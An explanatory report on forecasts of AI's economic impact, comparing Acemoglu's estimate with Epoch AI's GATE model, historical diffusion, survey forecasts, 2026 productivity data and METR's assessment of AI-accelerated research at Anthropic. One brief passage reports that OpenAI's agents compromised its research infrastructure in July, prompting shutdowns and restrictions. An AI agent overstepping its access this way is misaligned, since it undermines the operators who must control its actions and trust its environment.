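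As Erdil sets out, the estimate combines findings from several other studies. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. Automation would pay for itself on 23% of those. On these tasks AI saves a little under 30% of labour costs, and labour makes up roughly half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07% a year. The table changes one input at a time. The alternative values are invented.

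| Change | Tasks exposed | Profitable share | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| Automation usually pays | 20% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Larger savings | 20% | 23% | 40% | 1.8% |
| All three changes | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% |

No single input explains why the estimate is so low, since raising any one of them to 100% would still leave the gain below 5%. But the estimate comes from multiplying the three inputs, so moderately more optimistic values for all of them would make it much higher. For example, inputs of 40%, 60% and 30% would produce Goldman Sachs' forecast, which Acemoglu disputes, that generative AI will raise world output by 7% in a decade.

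The 23% figure has the weakest basis because it comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system to do one narrow job. A language model can do many jobs without being rebuilt for each, and the cost of running one at a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. The estimate of cost savings has better support because it comes from experiments with real users, including an early version of the customer-support study. But they measured people working with AI's help, so they provide little evidence about tasks that AI takes over completely.

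Erdil objects to the 20% figure, which describes tasks that language models could affect in 2023. Acemoglu defends this starting point by arguing that most effects within a decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. This assumption already looks doubtful for AI, since agents can now finish software jobs that would take a person several days, though it was reasonable for factories or drugs. Acemoglu also thinks 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

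Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same framework to newer studies. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and estimates that AI will raise productivity and output by 1.5% by 2035. This is more than twice Acemoglu's figure but far smaller than GATE's.

### What the remaining tasks do to the total

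Acemoglu's multiplication works well for small changes. But when AI makes some tasks much faster, the effect on output depends on the tasks it has not sped up.

Suppose AI does 80% of a job ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 28: 20 for the unchanged part and 8 for the part AI does. The job is done about 3.6 times faster (100/28). Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so the overall speed-up could never exceed five times.

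This example assumes that the job needs every task in fixed proportions. Economists usually allow some flexibility, since a firm with plenty of cheap analysis might get by with fewer meetings. A simplified version of the equation in GATE is

E = [s·aʳ + (1 − s)·hʳ]^(1/r)

E is effective labour, the amount of useful work the economy gets done compared with before. AI does a share s of the tasks, a is the amount of each of those tasks that gets done, and h is the amount of each remaining task that people do. The number r is below zero and sets how much a shortage of one task reduces the total. As r approaches minus infinity, tasks can no longer replace one another at all, and E is the smaller of a and h. GATE's default is r = −0.65.

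The result also depends on whether people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones. If AI supplies unlimited labour for 80% of tasks, effective labour multiplies by these amounts:

| | Displaced workers do nothing | Displaced workers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cannot replace one another | 1 | 5 |
| GATE's default | 12 | 59 |

The 5 is the same limit as in the 100-hour job, where the worker spends all the freed time on the unchanged part. AI can do the same things in all four cells, so the difference between 1 and 59 comes entirely from two assumptions about the economy. Nobody has good evidence on r for changes this large, because economists can estimate it only from the much smaller changes that have already happened.

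### How GATE turns computing power into output

Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) combines what engineers know about AI development with a standard model of economic growth. It measures AI progress by effective compute, not benchmark scores. Effective compute is the amount of calculation available to AI, adjusted for better software. If new algorithms halve the calculation needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

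In the model, a planner divides output each year among consumption, chips, research on better chips and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. Some of the chips train new AI models and the rest run existing ones.

Training determines which tasks AI can do. GATE assumes that this share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

share = s₀ + (1 − s₀) × log₁₀(C/C₀) / D

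Here s₀ is the share of tasks AI can do at the start, C is the effective compute behind the best model, C₀ is the level at which further automation begins, and D is the number of tenfold increases between C₀ and full automation. With invented values of s₀ = 10% and D = 5, every tenfold increase in effective compute would automate another 18% of tasks. Running a model for longer can substitute for some training. In the paper's example, using 100 times as much compute to run a model extends its abilities as much as using ten times as much to train it.

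The chips that run models supply "digital workers". Their number in each task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute one worker's output requires. GATE adds them to the human workers, calculates effective labour with the bottleneck equation, and combines the result with capital and a fixed factor such as land:

output = A × E^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is capital and F is the fixed factor. The exponents α and μ set how strongly output depends on each. A, the general level of technology, stays constant. The planner then invests part of the output in more chips, and the cycle repeats.

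This loop explains most of the fast growth. In an ordinary economy, investment can add machines but not workers, so each new machine adds less than the last. In GATE, investment can also add workers, in the form of AI running on chips. Once AI can do nearly everything, and unless land or another fixed input limits production, doubling both chips and machines roughly doubles output, so growth no longer has to slow down.

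Growth can accelerate well before full automation. Suppose AI supplies plentiful labour for 30% of tasks and the displaced workers move to the other 70%. With GATE's default r, effective labour rises to about 2.5 times its original level. If labour accounts for half of output, output rises by 57% before anyone builds extra capital, about as much as two and a half years of 20% growth. This roughly agrees with the simulations in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), where growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks.

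With Acemoglu's inputs instead (4.6% of tasks and a labour saving of 27%), the bottleneck equation gives a rise in output of about 0.7%, so the two methods nearly agree for small changes. Their forecasts are far apart because in Acemoglu's model AI makes a few tasks somewhat cheaper, while in GATE it supplies enormous numbers of new workers and pays for still more.

### The frictions in GATE and the missing ones

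GATE does include obstacles to growth. Expanding the supply of chips or capital quickly costs extra, research has diminishing returns, chips wear out, and the heat they produce limits how many the planet can support. Potlogea and Ho describe three further obstacles that users can switch on. One reduces the reward for research, because companies capture only part of its benefits. Another makes investors unsure how much AI will ever automate. The last prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three on, the simulated world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which Potlogea and Ho compare with the fastest years of growth in East Asia.

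They also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI advises against treating the model's outputs as precise predictions. The investment figures also call for caution. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, when the largest announced projects were around $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but concede that GATE may instead be wrong in ways that investors can see. That seems at least as likely, since even the research and uncertainty obstacles together only reduce the planned investment to about 15% of world output.

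GATE's most important omission for this dispute is diffusion. In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is able to and the chips are worth using. Nothing delays adoption, such as hospitals' old record systems or insurers' refusal to cover a machine's mistakes. The model also assumes that software can replace people in physical work without robots, and it leaves out shortages of training data. All of these simplifications make growth look faster.

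Other omissions make GATE's growth forecasts lower. The model holds the general level of technology constant, so AI never speeds up research in medicine or materials, and some AI researchers think it also understates how quickly AI could improve itself. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither confident sceptics of explosive growth nor confident believers in it have justified their certainty. GATE supports this conclusion because it shows that very fast growth is consistent with ordinary economics if AI can replace workers across a wide range of tasks. But it provides no independent evidence that AI will do so, because the link between compute and the tasks AI can perform is an assumption.

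### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David made the classic case for long delays. To explain why computers had done so little for productivity, he argued that electricity had been just as slow. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900, and did not reach half until about 1920.

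In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others. To do this, owners had to abandon buildings that still worked, and somebody had to learn how to design new ones. Manufacturing productivity accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration, in a statistical sense, to the spread of these motors.

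In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that national statistics mostly don't count the value a firm creates when it redesigns its work around a new technology. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity appears to drop by 10%. If the redesign then lets all 100 workers produce 115 units, productivity appears to jump by 28%, although the real improvement on the old method is 15%. For computers, they estimated that counting this investment would put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

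Disappointing early statistics are therefore weak evidence that a technology is useless, but they aren't evidence that it is useful either, because a firm's output also falls when it wastes a year on a bad redesign. Computers contributed to a productivity boom in the late 1990s, several years after David's paper, but the boom faded in the following decade.

### Whether AI could spread faster

Electrification may be a poor guide to the timing of AI's economic effects. Most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need, so an employer can give thousands of people a new AI tool in a day. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. New firms can also organise around AI from the start and take customers from firms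 that don't, as new factories did with electric motors.

A more radical possibility is that AI will do much of the integration itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. An AI agent might be able to connect old databases, write down how a department works, train the staff and test the new process. It could also fit chatbots into existing routines, which some Danish workers now do themselves.

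The arithmetic of the 100-hour job also applies to adoption. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a system, and half of that time goes on technical work and training. If AI did that half ten times faster, adoption would still take five and a half years, because regulators, insurers and staff would need as long as before. A small marketing firm, where nearly all the delay is technical, might finish in little more than a year. If this is right, AI that does its own integration would widen the gap between sectors, and the slow ones would become the bottleneck for the whole economy. This is mostly a prediction so far. Agents have become much better at software work, but there is little evidence that they have shortened adoption in large organisations.

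### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tries to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. It points out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of what AI will be able to do and how it will spread. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

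Participants first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Nearly all such jobs that take five days; taxis that drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
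| Rapid | Better than people at most mental and physical tasks | 14.0% |

They also forecast the US economy, once using their overall expectations and once for each of the three scenarios. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in GDP, overall and for the rapid scenario:

| Group | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
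| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in the late 2020s, or 2% in the rapid scenario. In the rapid scenario, they also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% now to 55% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mainly to an ageing population.

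Economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress are surprisingly low. In GATE, growth would be explosive if AI were better than people at most tasks and no more expensive, but the median economist expected one extra percentage point of growth. Economists most often explained this by slow and uneven diffusion, citing electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy and chips.

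The forecasts are very uncertain, which the medians don't show. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full range of forecasts for the rapid scenario, which gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 8.4% a year. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%.

Economists' growth forecasts may differ because they disagree about AI or about the economy. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite Cunningham for the view that most of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, but their own results suggest otherwise. They found that differences between their scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

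That figure probably understates the importance of capability. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-range forecasts concern the late 2040s, so two people who both assume rapid progress by 2030 can still imagine very different AI twenty years later. The dispute between Acemoglu and Erdil is also about capability. But the survey shows that most economists would not expect explosive growth even if they were convinced that AI will soon outperform people at most tasks.

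The sample has weaknesses, because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey and the economists included just two from the "well-known" category. The answers may also be out of date. In METR's tests, public models' time horizon already exceeds a working day, so the software part of the slow scenario may have arrived about four years early. Those tests are tidier than freelance jobs, and the scenarios cover much more than software, but anyone answering today would probably give the slow scenario less than 38.6%.

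### US productivity in late 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. Output rose while hours worked stayed flat.

One quarter's figure is weak evidence, though, because productivity is volatile from quarter to quarter, as Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the same figure at 3.6% a month earlier. Productivity grew by 2.4% over the past year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered to about its long-run average, over a period that includes almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

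Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity removes that effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that it grew by 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024. Output grew by 2.6% in 2025, while labour and capital together grew by 1.7%. Indeed Hiring Lab makes the same comparison and adds that software investment, which the Bureau uses as a rough sign of AI adoption, grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024.

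Building AI also adds to GDP, whether or not using it makes anyone more productive. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). A new data centre counts as investment even if its customers never benefit from it. Imported chips add much less, because GDP excludes imports. A forecaster who cites strong GDP growth as proof that AI is transforming work may therefore be counting money spent on building AI as a gain from using it.

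These figures can't confirm or refute Acemoglu's estimate, because an effect of 0.07 percentage points a year is far too small to detect when a routine revision can move annual productivity growth from 2.1% to 2.4%. They are also consistent with the 2.5% GDP growth that economists in the Chicago survey expected. The data clearly contradict only one of these forecasts, GATE's default path, which its creators had already said was not a prediction.

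Slower growth in total factor productivity during an investment boom could be the early part of a J-curve or a sign that the investment is being wasted. National totals can't distinguish between the two, because they mix the companies that sell AI with those that use it. For instance, productivity over the past year fell by 0.1% in US manufacturing and rose by 5.0% in all nonfinancial corporations, but neither figure measures how much AI the firms used. The evidence for a J-curve would be stronger if total factor productivity began to grow faster in the industries that had spent the most on reorganising around AI, without another large increase in investment.

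## AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies are a good place to test whether slow adoption explains AI's small effect on the economy so far. Their staff get the newest models before customers do, understand them well, and have very large budgets for running them. They can rebuild their own tools to suit AI agents, and no insurer or medical regulator has to approve an experiment. If AI hardly sped up work there, forecasters could not blame old computer systems or cautious managers. A large speed-up would show that AI can do valuable work when there are few obstacles to using it, but it would not show how far the result applies to other kinds of work.

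In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

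The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. Anthropic could also decline requests, and it cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is the team's judgment, not a calculated confidence interval.

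Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

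Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR noted that criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies, which gives it some incentive to stay on good terms with Anthropic. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. They were therefore probably not just confirming what they already believed. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

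### What "twice as fast" measures

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of roughly 15.

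The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that the size of a point depends on assumptions about how much harder one task is than another. Suppose the best model can do tasks rated 100 in one year, 110 in the next and 130 in the year after. The rate of progress has doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. But if the tasks rated 130 should have been rated 121, the rate has risen by only a tenth. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

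The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

Anthropic may instead have made a single large jump with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new, larger tier, and suggests that progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and the scores of later unreleased models make a jump alone less plausible. dprkay found that the data also fit a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.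 If that is what happened, Anthropic's progress has sped up, but by less than the headline figure.

The critics' question about what benchmarks measure applies here too. Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to the benchmarks it uses internally. The index also measures little of a model's ability to choose a research direction or judge a result, and models were much weaker at these in METR's own tests. On Epoch AI's staff tasks, a small outside check, Anthropic's average rose by 17 points between October and November, so at least some of its recent progress seems to carry over to messier work.

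### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another favoured a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

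AI seems to help mostly by making experiments quicker to set up. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Working on its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Measures of activity have grown much faster than the index. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In informal polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Self-reports like these can be wrong, as programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

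Epoch AI looked for the same effect in public records of work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, the main contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

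These figures are compatible with a doubling of progress. Ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful, and researchers with a good idea still have to wait for a training run.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measured its own agents more directly, by estimating how often they complete the work its researchers give them. It published the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these shares of tasks completed without human help:

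| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure capability alone. Researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work, which lowers its success rate, or they may learn which jobs suit it, which raises the rate.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Even for technical work within one company, then, a general score would be a poor guide to which tasks a researcher could hand over.

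METR's curve can convert the table into a rough time horizon. If the two bands represent tasks of about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the October figures give a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newest checkable tasks, about 12 times the October horizon.

That looks like a large drop in performance due to messiness, but some of it may come from how people measure human time. METR compares AI with skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its own small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, familiarity alone could explain a gap of this size. The two results also come from different sets of models, and some of the researchers' requests may have been impossible.

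OpenAI had published a similar report in September, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*. In it, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But agents did very little high-level planning, and people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and, along with computing power, to become the main bottlenecks.

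Even OpenAI faces obstacles to adopting AI. In July its agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it added further restrictions because of evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up about 85% of the difference. A company with many projects and interchangeable chips can work around such restrictions far more easily than a hospital can work around a rule about who may read a scan.

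### Scientists outside AI

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. That would be about 15% of a 45-hour week, compared with a 3% saving for Danish chatbot users in 2024. Both percentages rely on people's own estimates of the time they saved.

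About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

Science can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test all 10. If AI helps it think of 20 and test 12, it gets 20% more results, although its backlog grows by 8 a month. The survey shows which step limits research but does not measure how many more discoveries scientists make.

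AI researchers can automate much more of their testing than researchers in fields such as biology, because their experiments run on computers. A biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, however quickly an AI suggests the next experiment. AI research is therefore probably close to the best case for AI-assisted science, though AI researchers still need scarce chips to test their ideas.

### How forecasters used the evidence

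In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four without faster growth in training compute, software has to contribute three units, so software progress must triple.

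Researchers' labour is only one input to software progress, because they also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute held fixed, tripling software progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. The table applies the same steps to the other figures from METR's assessment:

| Overall pace of progress | Software progress | Labour speed-up needed |
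|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra allows for a smaller contribution from AI and estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first and each later one takes more work. A tenfold speed-up would be as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had considered even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely.

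Cotra points out that a tenfold gain is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but the polls are too unreliable to confirm it. The formula also relies on the strong assumption that extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power indefinitely. If experiments limit progress more than labour does, labour would have to speed up even more to double progress, or something other than AI must have contributed more than METR thinks.

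Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, as better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Progress would accelerate this way only if researchers speed up faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a year's worth of progress makes research 50% faster, while the next year's worth takes 30% more work. The next step then takes 1.3/1.5, or about 87%, of a year, and each later step is shorter still. If the next step takes 60% more work instead, it lasts about 107% of a year, and progress slows down. A doubling of the current pace doesn't show which case applies. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

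Cotra also believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its own safety policy. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, whereas METR's baseline period includes a slow stretch. Progress at twice METR's baseline rate could therefore fall short of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold in July, but agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low at that time.

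The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in November. In August, it had reported that they were only slightly shorter than before. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, five days after METR's assessment, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. All the forecasters behind the update agreed on this, although the one with the shortest forecast had previously given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

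Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is more relevant than a high exam score because it concerns the work whose automation they are trying to forecast. But estimates for a single company are a narrow basis for moving a forecast by more than a year, especially when METR's own estimate ranges from a modest speed-up to a tripling.

### From the laboratory to the economy

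Even a reliable estimate for Anthropic would not apply directly to other employers. AI research consists largely of software and experiments that a computer can score, which is the kind of work reinforcement learning suits best. Most failed experiments waste computing power but harm nobody. Researchers can also fix the models or tools themselves when something goes wrong, whereas an accountant has to wait for the next release.

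Few employers would spend as much on AI per worker as OpenAI does. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than list prices, but a company that employs writers at $70,000 a year could not justify spending anything close to $600,000 a year on AI for each of them.

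The result also concerns an early step between benchmark scores and economic effects. Anthropic's researchers are paid to make better models, and METR's published evidence measures their output with benchmark scores. AI therefore appears to have helped raise scores faster, but the result is not evidence about the later steps.

Forecasters can reply that faster AI research, unlike faster work in law or other fields, could produce models that are better at everything, including the tasks where current models fail. Developers could work on reliability, visual computer use and judgment, and build agents that learn a firm's unwritten habits. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed an exception for recursive self-improvement, and METR's finding makes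 that exception more relevant than it was in 2025.

Doubling the pace of AI research would halve the wait for any missing ability that more research can supply, which is a good answer to critics who point to what current models can't do. The answer is weaker against obstacles outside the laboratory, because courts, clinical trials and hospital budgets would not speed up at the same rate. It also depends on faster progress in the missing abilities, whereas the published acceleration is for well-specified tasks, where models were already strongest.

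AI companies' sales are some evidence that customers value the improvements. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. This growth is hard to explain if better scores bring no practical benefit.

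The growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company is growing faster than before. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so as Anthropic's share of the total increases, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, which may be more or less than what they gain from it.
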